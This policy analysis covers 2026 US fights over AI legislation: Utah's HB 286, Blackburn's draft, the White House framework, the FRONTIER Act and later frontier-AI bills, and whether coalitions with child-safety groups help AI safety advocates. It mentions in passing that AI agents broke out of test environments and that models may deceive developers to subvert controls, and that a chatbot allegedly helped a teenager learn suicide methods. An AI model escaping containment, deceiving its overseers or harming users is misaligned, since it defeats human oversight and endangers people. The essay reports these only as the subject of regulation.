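Colorado's law on AI bias made it easier to persuade Republicans to support preemption, which also threatened state laws on frontier AI. The Colorado law therefore did some harm to the cause of AI safety advocates, who had not asked for it. The harm is hard to measure, because Congress might well have considered a moratorium anyway. The technology industry disliked having 50 sets of rules on any subject, and SB 1047 had alarmed it at least as much as anything in Colorado.

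The coalition's benefit is easier to see. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both became law within six months of the Senate vote, and the House version of the moratorium would have barred California and New York from enforcing them until 2035. AI safety advocates were far too weak to defeat the moratorium alone, since the public campaign against it relied almost entirely on other people's concerns.

The fight also complicates the claim about parties. Many of the Republicans who defended state AI laws would have hated Colorado's, and the 17 governors who signed Sanders's letter had no sympathy for rules on equity. They could still join a coalition with unions and civil rights groups because its members had to agree only that states should be able to legislate, whatever the laws contained. A package bill would lack this advantage, since its supporters would have to vote for each other's rules.

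## Child safety and frontier rules in Republican proposals of 2026

Child safety is the subject most likely to get lawmakers who otherwise disagree to vote for each other's AI rules. In a poll cited in Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, 90% of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the technology industry. In early 2026, two Republican proposals combined child safety with frontier rules: a short bill from a Utah legislator and a draft of nearly 300 pages from Senator Marsha Blackburn. The White House then published a framework that kept child safety but left out frontier rules.

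### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican in the Utah House, introduced HB 286, the AI Transparency Act, in January 2026. Its frontier rules closely follow California's SB 53. The late January text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), has the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same definition of a catastrophe. It would have required large developers to publish and follow a "public safety plan" for catastrophic risks, much like the framework California requires.

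Fiefia added a second plan, for child protection, that California's law does not require. A large frontier developer would have needed one if it ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. The plan had to address the risk that the chatbot would treat a child in a way that, if a person did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. The developer would also have had to publish a summary of its child safety tests before putting a new model into the chatbot.

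One state office would have received incident reports about both kinds of risk, normally within 15 days. The same protections would have covered employees who reported either kind, and the same fines would have applied, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The child safety rules did not weaken the frontier rules, which were stricter than California's in two respects. The frontier rules set a higher fine for repeat violations and would have required companies to report any theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt.

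Supporters mostly talked about children. *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that Fiefia presented the bill to a committee alongside the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Fiefia told legislators about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide and who, he said, had used ChatGPT to learn how. He blamed OpenAI for rushing out a new model to beat a competitor and ignoring its own safety protocols. His criticism was a reason to make companies follow their safety plans for any kind of danger, so the story supported both halves of the bill.

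On 12 February the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda" without explaining why. According to Axios' *Scoop: White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026), White House officials had also spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. A source told Axios that the officials had proposed no changes and that nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy them.

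Many Republicans objected to this pressure. Governor Spencer Cox said states should lead on AI policy, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). Republican state lawmakers protested on Utah's behalf in a joint letter, described in the law firm Mintz's briefing *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). An opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), called the bill "measured".

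Even so, Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader in the Utah House, moved to "circle" the bill, or set it aside, and the House never held a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The House speaker said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the subject.

### Was child safety a cover?

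The harshest attack on HB 286 was *The AI Safety Racket*, published by The Dossier, a partisan site that sided with the White House. It accuses "leftist activists" of using children to smuggle AI regulation into Republican states, and dismisses the bill's child safety language as "mere window dressing". It points out that Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of SB 53's sponsors, were behind the Utah campaign, and that the Secure AI Project had commissioned the poll showing support for the bill. It also reports that Encode gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 five days before he introduced the bill.

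The Dossier is right that the bill's main structure came from California and that its child safety rules covered only the largest developers. A small company that built a companion app for teenagers on a modest model would have had no duties, which is odd for a law mainly about children. But nobody hid the frontier rules, which came first in the text. Fiefia's announcement on Utah Policy, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, mentioned risks to both children and public safety. Supporters sometimes stressed the popular half of the bill. *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*, ARI's defense of the bill, listed the child safety plan, the whistleblower protections and cyber threats, but left out weapons and loss of control.

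This kind of attack is a real drawback of joining the two causes. Campaigning mainly on children makes it easier for opponents to accuse an AI safety group of bad faith, and the accusation is harder to answer when the same few organisations appear in state after state. However, a frontier-only bill in Utah would have had the same sponsors and funders, so The Dossier could have run most of the article anyway.

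In his December 2025 order, Trump proposed exempting child safety laws from federal preemption. Two months later, White House officials tried to stop a bill that was half about child safety and half about frontier rules, most likely because of the frontier rules. Axios notes that the bill resembled SB 53, which David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had criticised. Adding child safety provisions therefore did not protect the frontier rules from an opponent determined to stop them.

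Pairing the frontier rules with child safety rules did not cause their defeat either. Leicht predicted that a rich opponent would let the child safety rules through in return for removing the frontier clause. Axios's source described no such offer, and Fiefia kept both parts in the bill until it died. A plain copy of SB 53 would have faced the same opposition in Utah, without the support of the parents who testified for HB 286.

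### Blackburn's draft

Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who in 2025 agreed to a deal on Cruz's moratorium and then abandoned the deal, released her own national plan, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, on 18 March 2026. The law firm Alston & Bird counts 17 titles in it. Blackburn's office groups most of them under "4 Cs" in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

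| Heading | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Children | A duty of care for AI developers; the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would make social media platforms take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors; rules for chatbots and AI companions; an end to Section 230; lawsuits against developers over defective AI systems |
| Creators | A rule that training AI on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use; the NO FAKES Act, against unauthorised digital replicas of people; standards for labelling AI-generated content |
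| Conservatives | Outside audits for bias against political views; Trump's order against "woke AI" in government, written into law |
| Communities | Quarterly reports on jobs lost to AI; protection from higher electricity bills caused by data centres; a programme in the Energy Department to evaluate advanced AI for loss of control and use as a weapon |
| Innovation | Legal authority for CAISI, the government's testing centre; new test facilities, prizes and shared computing power for researchers |

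Blackburn's draft AI bill would have ended Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, two years after the bill passed, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). The draft also included reporting requirements for frontier developers, as Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* notes. Its Energy Department programme resembles the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

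Blackburn's package is about as broad as anything AI safety advocates fear from a coalition with the left, but no progressive ally asked her for it. She filled it with subjects that appeal to parents, country musicians and conservatives who think chatbots are biased against them. Advocates who avoid the left to keep their bills narrow could end up with a bill like this one.

Blackburn's office published a list of supporters in April, *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). The list includes four groups that work on risks from advanced AI (ARI, Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network) alongside the Motion Picture Association, Concerned Women for America and ParentsSOS, a group of bereaved parents. Mike Davis, who had helped Bannon defeat the moratorium, called the draft "a major MAGA victory".

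Most of the supporters quoted in the press release praised the provisions that served their own cause. The record labels and songwriters welcomed the copyright rules, and ParentsSOS welcomed KOSA. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network praised the Energy Department's testing for loss of control, which none of the child safety or copyright groups mentioned. Even Brad Carson of ARI spoke only about families, workers and public trust. Any group would mention its own cause first in a short quotation, but these quotations are no evidence that the other members would have fought for the frontier rules.

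Critics objected to the draft's size. The technology think tank ITIF argued in *AI and Kids Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* (2026) that some of its child safety provisions had very little to do with AI. Each addition brought opponents who might not have cared about frontier rules. Ending Section 230 threatened every social media platform, and the copyright rule threatened almost every AI developer. Nathan Leamer, who campaigns for lighter AI rules, also attacked the bill, but Blackburn told The Daily Signal that Trump had specifically asked her to write it.

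In August 2026 Senator Blackburn's office was still calling the measure a discussion draft on its website. By then she had put her effort into a much smaller package, which her spokesperson described in June as covering "kids, creators, and communities" through KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification. The spokesperson did not mention the Energy Department programme or any reporting by frontier developers.

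Of all the American cases so far, this comes closest to the first claim, that frontier rules stay in a package only until serious bargaining begins. Blackburn's first draft covered loss of control, but within three months she was negotiating over one that apparently did not. But the publicly described package also lacked the end of Section 230, the reports on jobs, the audits for political bias and the electricity-bill protections. Blackburn had kept the two bills she had long sponsored, plus age checks. None of the June reports says that the White House asked her to drop the frontier rules or that she traded them for something else. Trump had also signed his order on voluntary testing of frontier models that month, which may have made the subject seem less urgent to both sides.

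### The White House framework

The White House published its four-page National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence on 20 March, two days after Blackburn's draft. In it, the administration asked Congress to override many state AI laws. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains that the framework carried out an instruction in Trump's December order. Transformer suggests that the administration timed the release to counter Blackburn.

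The framework's main subjects were popular ones, each with limits that protected companies:

- **Child safety.** Congress should require "commercially reasonable" age checks and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm, but avoid rules that could lead to excessive litigation.
- **Energy.** Data centre companies should pay for the power they need, and permits should be easier to get.
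- **Copyright.** Congress should protect people from unauthorised AI copies of their voice or likeness. The administration maintained that training on copyrighted work is legal and wanted the courts to decide.

The framework also had short sections on free speech and worker training. Officials wanted no new federal agency for AI and preferred to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. According to Whitford and Hughes (2026), Sacks called child safety the "most salient" part of the framework.

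Transformer found nothing in the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence on bioweapons, loss of control or the kind of reporting that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require, and nothing on algorithmic discrimination or mass unemployment. DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists "mitigating national security concerns" among the framework's topics, but the framework proposed no duties for frontier developers to replace the state laws it would override.

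AI safety advocates fear almost exactly this outcome, a federal law that satisfies parents, homeowners and singers and leaves catastrophic risk out. Preemption makes it worse. In the invented example, a package with a 50% chance of passing beat a narrow bill with a 20% chance if the frontier rules had more than a 40% chance of surviving in it. That assumed that a package without them would do no harm. Suppose instead that the package also overrides state frontier laws, and that losing those laws costs half as much as gaining the federal rules is worth. If *s* is again the chance that the rules survive, the package is better only if

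0.50 × (*s* − 0.5 × (1 − *s*)) > 0.20, that is, *s* > 0.60.

An advocate should therefore demand more certainty before supporting a package with preemption. In the White House's version, *s* was close to zero from the start.

A broad coalition was not to blame for this, however, because the text never had a frontier clause to bargain away. The administration wrote the text, and had been trying for nearly a year to override state AI laws despite the coalition's opposition. The text also left out algorithmic bias, so AI ethics advocates did no better than AI safety advocates. Even if the two camps had never spoken to each other, White House officials would still have had good reason to choose child safety, which was popular, to help an unpopular bill.

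A more careful version of the charge is that the coalition had shown its opponents what to offer. In 2025 even ARI had argued against the moratorium by citing children and musicians, and the framework offered something to both. This is plausible, but parents and songwriters were already making those arguments loudly themselves, and the most AI safety advocates could have done was not repeat them.

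Transformer describes the framework as an attempt to drive "a partisan wedge" into the loose coalition worried about AI by giving Republican voters what they cared about most. It did not work well at first. Within days, conservative organisations including the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies launched the Alliance for a Better Future, which planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 campaigning for tougher rules, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*. In April the alliance endorsed Blackburn's draft, which included frontier rules, as the best basis for a national standard.

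### The offer to child safety groups

In June the White House tried a more direct approach. Axios' *Scoop: White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported on 8 June that officials were negotiating with Blackburn, offering to support her bills in return for preemption of some state AI laws. The same day, officials met four groups that work on child safety or sexual abuse. The Washington Post first reported the meeting.

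Politico's *White House's new push to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that White House officials sought the views of the American Principles Project, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the Ethics and Public Policy Center, and the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network. Officials asked whether the groups would support a package built around the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores check users' ages. They also asked about overriding some state laws on children's online safety. Officials met separately with technology companies, reportedly Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. A White House official said afterwards that nobody had agreed to anything and that the administration had no position on the proposals.

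Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* identifies three of the four invited groups as conservative, and two belonged to the new Alliance for a Better Future. None of the reports mentions an invitation to Common Sense Media, the children's group that had supported SB 53, or to any AI safety group.

The groups neither accepted the offer nor rejected it outright. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project told Politico that they had also asked for rules on chatbots, such as the GUARD Act, a bill to protect children who use them. Some made their support depend on this, and would give up state child safety laws only in exchange for strong federal rules on the same subjects. One anonymous conservative advocate said it was "not normal" to trade children's safety bills for any wider preemption, and did not want to block state action that the groups might need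 later.

The child safety groups were willing to bargain, as Leicht predicted, and their terms included no frontier rule. But those terms would have left state frontier laws in force. If Congress overrode only state laws on subjects that the package covered, a package without frontier rules would not affect SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Blackburn's office described its plan the same way, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*. Under such a plan, AI safety advocates would have been better off with no frontier clause than with a weak one, which might have overridden stronger state laws.

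It is unclear whether the White House would have accepted such limits. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported later in June that White House factions disagreed about how much state law to override, and that child safety groups were uncomfortable with overriding state laws at all. Free-market advocates also disliked the bargain. Loesel (2026) complained in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* that it would "trade free expression online for free markets".

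Meanwhile, the House passed its own children's package, the KIDS Act, 267 to 117 on 29 June. Its version of KOSA omitted the duty of care that Blackburn considered essential. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reports that two Democratic senators opposed tying child safety to preemption at all. Richard Blumenthal, a sponsor of both KOSA and the Hawley-Blumenthal frontier bill, said preemption should not be part of it, "period". Maria Cantwell saw no need to link child safety to "bad AI policy".

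Supporters were still promoting a compromise in July. The Daily Signal's *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026) favoured overriding only state laws that conflicted directly with federal ones. By the end of September, efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled in Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### How child safety could help frontier oversight

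Some people who work on AI policy think that pressure to protect children helps frontier rules even when a particular bill omits those rules. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Transformer in late 2025 that concern about children had made safety a topic of conversation in AI, "as opposed to just, how do we win the race against China". His group had backed an early version of AB 1064, a California bill that would have required developers to have their products audited for safety. Legislators weakened the bill before Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

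Weiss compared an AI model to a new car seat, which has to pass tests before anyone can put a child in it. To require such tests for AI, a government needs auditors, access to companies' products and the power to act on the results, all of which frontier oversight also needs. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, argued that adults are as vulnerable as children to manipulation by a chatbot's flattery, so rules on product design would protect everyone.

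Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was more cautious. He favoured federal requirements for transparency and audits at frontier companies, with risks to children treated as one part of the system, and worried that separate laws on separate dangers would leave a patchwork. One reason to expect a patchwork, given in Leicht's essay on child safety, is that companies have an interest in narrow fixes such as age limits. When a child gets around one, they can blame the child, the parents or the school.

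HB 286 shows that the system Brundage wanted can be written into a bill, since one office would have received reports about both chatbots that harm children and models that escape control. The overlap is limited, because a test for whether a chatbot encourages self-harm doesn't measure whether it can help design a pathogen. But a state that had learned to collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers for one purpose could use that experience for the other.

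Much depends on which child safety rules pass. White House officials presented two bills as the core of their June package. The bills cover the design of social media platforms and the age of people who download apps, and neither would require AI developers to test a model before releasing it.

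## The Great American AI Act and the bills that followed it

On 4 June 2026, four days before the White House met the child safety groups, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which did contain frontier rules. It offered AI safety advocates much of what they had asked Congress for, but in exchange it would have blocked many state AI laws for three years. The most prominent AI safety groups rejected it. Leicht blames their alliances for the rejection, so the episode is a fairly direct test of whether a broad coalition limits the bargains its members can make.

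### What the draft offered

The frontier rules were in the first of the draft's four titles and borrowed heavily from the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers would have had to publish reports on their models and notify CAISI, the government's testing centre, of critical safety incidents. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers.

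The draft's most demanding provision would have required each large developer to hire a private "independent verification organization", licensed by CAISI, to examine it twice a year. The auditors would have checked whether the company obeyed the law and whether its framework was good enough. California's SB 53 has no such check. The draft would also have established CAISI in law and, by Leicht's account, given it more money.

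Some definitions were stricter than the states' and others looser. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that companies had to report some incidents even if nobody had been hurt. But the definition of an incident left out models that deceive their developers to evade controls, and companies with revenue below $50 million did not count as frontier developers.

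The other three titles dealt with the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. Employers would have had to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in mass layoffs. The sponsors also added text from a dozen earlier bills, on subjects such as fraud, liquid cooling for data centres and AI lessons in schools. Obernolte had sponsored four of these. So the draft was a package bill, but most of its additions already had support in both parties, and DLA Piper lists no title on algorithmic bias, copyright or child safety.

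In exchange, states would have lost the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model, with development defined as anything a developer did before deployment. States could still have enforced general laws and rules on how deployed chatbots treat their users. DLA Piper concludes that the clause could have overridden all three state frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says it would not have, but DLA Piper's reading fits the quoted wording better because those laws specifically regulate frontier developers.

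The main federal duties would also have expired after three years. If Congress had then renewed the preemption but not the duties, frontier developers would have faced neither federal nor state rules.

### Who refused it, and why

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists unions and consumer advocates among the other opponents. More than 130 civil society groups and some state lawmakers also opposed it. The main objection was preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the idea had brought Trahan significant pushback before the text came out.

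Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, complained that the draft left out many issues, even though its sponsors had included two of his own bills. One would expect such a complaint to lead to a broader package, yet in July Lieu took up a very narrow idea. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill of his that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

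Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which had campaigned for New York's RAISE Act, said the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". She argued that it traded away laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return". Both claims are overstated, because the draft included regular audits of the largest developers and would have left most laws on how companies use AI in force. But a law like Utah's HB 286, with its child safety tests for new models, might have fallen under the ban.

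AI safety groups gave similar reasons. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He also said state laws did far more than the draft on child safety and consumer protection, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. His group is mainly concerned with advanced AI, but it argued against a title on frontier AI partly by citing issues that other groups work on.

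### "The Flood"

Leicht responded in July with *The Flood*, an essay about the money AI company employees would soon have to spend on politics. It describes the draft as a federal version of the most ambitious state frontier laws, with better enforcement. Leicht thought the safety gains were unmistakable and that people could reasonably disagree about whether they were worth the preemption. But the leading AI safety groups called preemption a nonstarter and evidence that industry had captured the process.

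Leicht was most critical of ARI, the advocacy group connected to the Public First network of super PACs, which ran advertisements against Trahan. By Leicht's account, the campaign linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings but did not mention the draft's effect on AI safety. One advertisement ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

The essay attributes this behaviour to two bets by the coalition. The first was to wait, expecting state laws and public concern to keep improving the terms on offer. The second was to keep the alliance, from the Democratic left to the populist right, that had defeated the 2025 moratorium. Leicht argues that most of its members, such as unions and child safety groups, "would never go for" preemption in exchange for narrow frontier rules, and that the alliance could not easily be repurposed. The danger was that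 AI safety's champions would end up acting like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat".

The draft was probably never going to pass, so Leicht thought the advertisements would do their harm later, when a politician who cared about frontier safety but disagreed with the coalition about privacy, copyright or the economy saw what had happened to Trahan and decided to stay quiet. Leicht proposed funding many separate AI safety organisations, each able to speak to a different political camp, so that the parties could fight over the rest of an AI bill while leaving the frontier rules intact.

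This is the best American evidence so far for the claim about effort. An AI safety organisation spent money attacking the sponsor of federal frontier rules, using its partners' arguments. If DLA Piper is right about the clause, many laws protecting people from chatbots already on the market would have survived it, so the imagery also exaggerated the stakes.

### Were the state laws worth more?

The coalition replied that the state laws were worth more than the draft and that Congress would eventually offer something better. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it overrode so much state law. Someone who cared only about catastrophic risk could therefore have rejected the draft for the first reason, regardless of what their coalition partners wanted.

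Losing a state rule matters little where a federal rule matches it. The main losses would have been the state provisions that went further than the draft, such as the power of New York's new office to write its own rules, and any stronger laws that states might have passed in the following three years. States had been improving on one another's laws quickly, as Illinois had with its audits.

An invented example shows how the bet on a better deal works. Suppose the June draft would have added 40 units of protection, after subtracting the state laws it displaced, and a later bill without preemption would add 60. Waiting is then the better choice if the later bill's chance of passing is more than two thirds (40 ÷ 60) of the June draft's. If the draft had a 10% chance, the later bill would need about 7%. Leicht himself thought the draft was almost certain to fail, in which case even a very small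 chance of passing the later bill would justify waiting. The example leaves out the harm from delay, which is large if a catastrophe could come within a few years, and the chance that later offers get worse.

### The frontier rules leave the package

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It had the same four co-sponsors as the June draft, for a total of three sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the bill the "frontier-oversight core" of the earlier draft. The bill left out the draft's titles on jobs, cybersecurity and research.

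The sponsors kept the frontier rules and dropped the rest of the package, the opposite of what one would expect from Leicht's "Christmas tree" argument. Their reason may have been procedural. Trahan's office describes the bill as the draft's "Commerce-focused portions", which suggests that they kept what belonged to their own committee. The dropped provisions included the whistleblower protections, which mattered to AI safety advocates.

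The frontier rules also became stronger. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill set duties in three tiers:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly compliance audit |
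| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives companies 72 hours to report incidents, which now include the theft of model weights and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls. The June draft had left out such deception. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million for every day it continues, so a 30-day violation could cost a company $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

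The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. DLA Piper's summary of the June draft mentions no such power. A first suspension order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on fresh findings. Defying an order would carry fines of up to $10 million a day. But no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds by any other route.

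The sponsors also narrowed the preemption. The June draft would have preempted state rules on developing any AI model. The July bill would preempt only state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, and only for catastrophic risk from frontier models. It explicitly exempted laws protecting minors, rules on how companies use AI, and general laws. The summary names California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier laws as the targets.

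The new clause was worse in one respect, because it had no expiry date. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objected that preemption would start at once, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's own deadlines support this objection. Officials would have had 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have had up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if officials had issued a licence on the day the rules were due, a company could have waited about 18 months to hire one. ARI also criticised the bill for letting developers decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justified releasing it.

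Other critics came to support the bill. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", Leicht thought it "actually worth going for", and Nathan Calvin of Encode said it was meaningfully better than the draft. Trahan's office assembled these quotations in *What They're Saying*, a collection promoting the bill, so they are a favourable sample, but several of the speakers had criticised the June version.

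The July bill would have overridden state frontier laws in return for federal frontier rules. Support from two groups is hard to reconcile with Leicht's claim that the coalition's other members would never accept this trade. The Alliance for a Better Future, which conservative family groups had helped to launch, praised the bill as a targeted approach. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology, also supported it, according to a press release archived by Capitol Releases. In the release, Trahan credits the group's criticism for many of the bill's improvements.

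By July the partners had less to lose, because the preemption clause now spared state laws on children and consumers. The only state laws left to give up were those that AI safety advocates cared about most. Some partners may have been refusing to give up their own laws, which Leicht took for a refusal to accept preemption in exchange for frontier safety. The remaining resistance from ARI was about frontier oversight.

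### A letter that put children second

The July bill stalled anyway and is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In August and early September, the public learned of more AI agents breaking out of their test environments, but Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) found politicians busy with other things and half of Congress on recess.

In the Senate, members of both parties were negotiating their own bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that they might introduce it the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the draft, citing Reuters. The bill would override state AI laws, let the government block unsafe models, and place a duty of care on AI companies, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable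 steps to prevent harm. This was probably the bill that other reports attribute to Senate Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who had not reached a deal by early October.

On 16 September, two days after Stan's article, 20 organisations wrote to Thune and to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. The letter, published by ARI (2026), says that the most advanced systems "present substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The signatories demanded that the government set binding safety standards for advanced AI, require independent evaluations before companies deployed models internally or externally, and set a federal floor that left states free to go further.

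Seven or eight of the organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, work mainly on risks from advanced AI. Most focus mainly on other issues. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen are consumer groups, Common Cause and Issue One work on democracy, and the Institute for Family Studies is a conservative research group. Alex Bores, who had lost his primary in June, signed as an individual.

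The letter calls the three demands a minimum and "a necessary foundation". Further safety rules for chatbots that children use appear only near the end, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". Common Sense Media signed the letter even though its main cause is children. Nothing in the letter concerns bias, copyright, jobs or electricity bills. This is evidence that partners don't always pull a coalition's message towards their own causes.

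The groups gave up little by signing the letter, though. None had to drop a bill of its own, and the House had passed a children's package in June, so child safety did not depend on this bill. Nobody asked Common Sense Media to reject a good children's law because it lacked frontier rules, which is the situation that worries Leicht. No trade union, artists' group or large civil rights organisation signed, which also suggests that a coalition can keep its focus partly because some groups are absent.

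The demand about state law supports part of Leicht's account. The coalition's members agreed to make preserving state powers a condition of any federal bill, and Public Knowledge signed the letter two months after supporting a bill that did not meet that condition. But the AI safety groups wanted the condition as much as anyone. The letter warns against giving up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". Bullock objected to the June draft for the same reason.

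### Preemption disappears

By October many Democrats considered the FRONTIER Act a nonstarter because of its preemption clause, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Party leaders were also annoyed that Trahan had bypassed them. Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California said they disliked the clause and were preparing an alternative. Maria Cantwell, who was in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee if Democrats won, published a framework for "constant oversight" of frontier models that did not mention preemption.

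Not every new offer was better than the last. In mid-October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

Democrats won control of Congress in November. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act (Targeted News Service), and Jacobs and Beyer released the outline of their SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. All three bills deal with frontier models, and none overrides stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's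 politically acceptable".

Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's would require a company to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent verifiers.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used internally or released to the public. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Officials could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of AI research, which in practice would let them forbid fully automated AI development. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders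 almost at once, but the bill's drawback is that most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, they would take effect in December 2028.

| Proposal | Who checks the models? | Can the government stop a release? | State laws | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Licensed private auditors | No such power in DLA Piper's summary | Overrides rules on developing AI models for three years | Three Republicans, three Democrats |
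| FRONTIER Act, July | Private auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Yes, in an emergency | Overrides frontier rules on three subjects, with no end date | The same six |
| Senate draft, September | Not reported | Yes | Overrides state AI laws | Under negotiation between the parties |
| FRONTIER Act, revised November | Independent verifiers | Yes | Keeps stronger state laws | Trahan; Obernolte not formally a sponsor |
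| SAFE AI Act, November outline | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Keeps stronger state laws | Two Democrats, one Republican |
| MONITOR Act, December | Independent verifiers | Yes, release needs approval | Keeps stronger state laws | Schiff; no Republican |

None of these proposals is law. Any bill this Congress does not pass will expire on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

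### Who improved the terms?

AI safety advocates who refused the June draft can point to better proposals within six months, which would give the government more power and would not preempt stronger state laws. The coalition's pressure, the summer's AI incidents, and the elections could explain the improvement. They affected different parts of the bills at different times.

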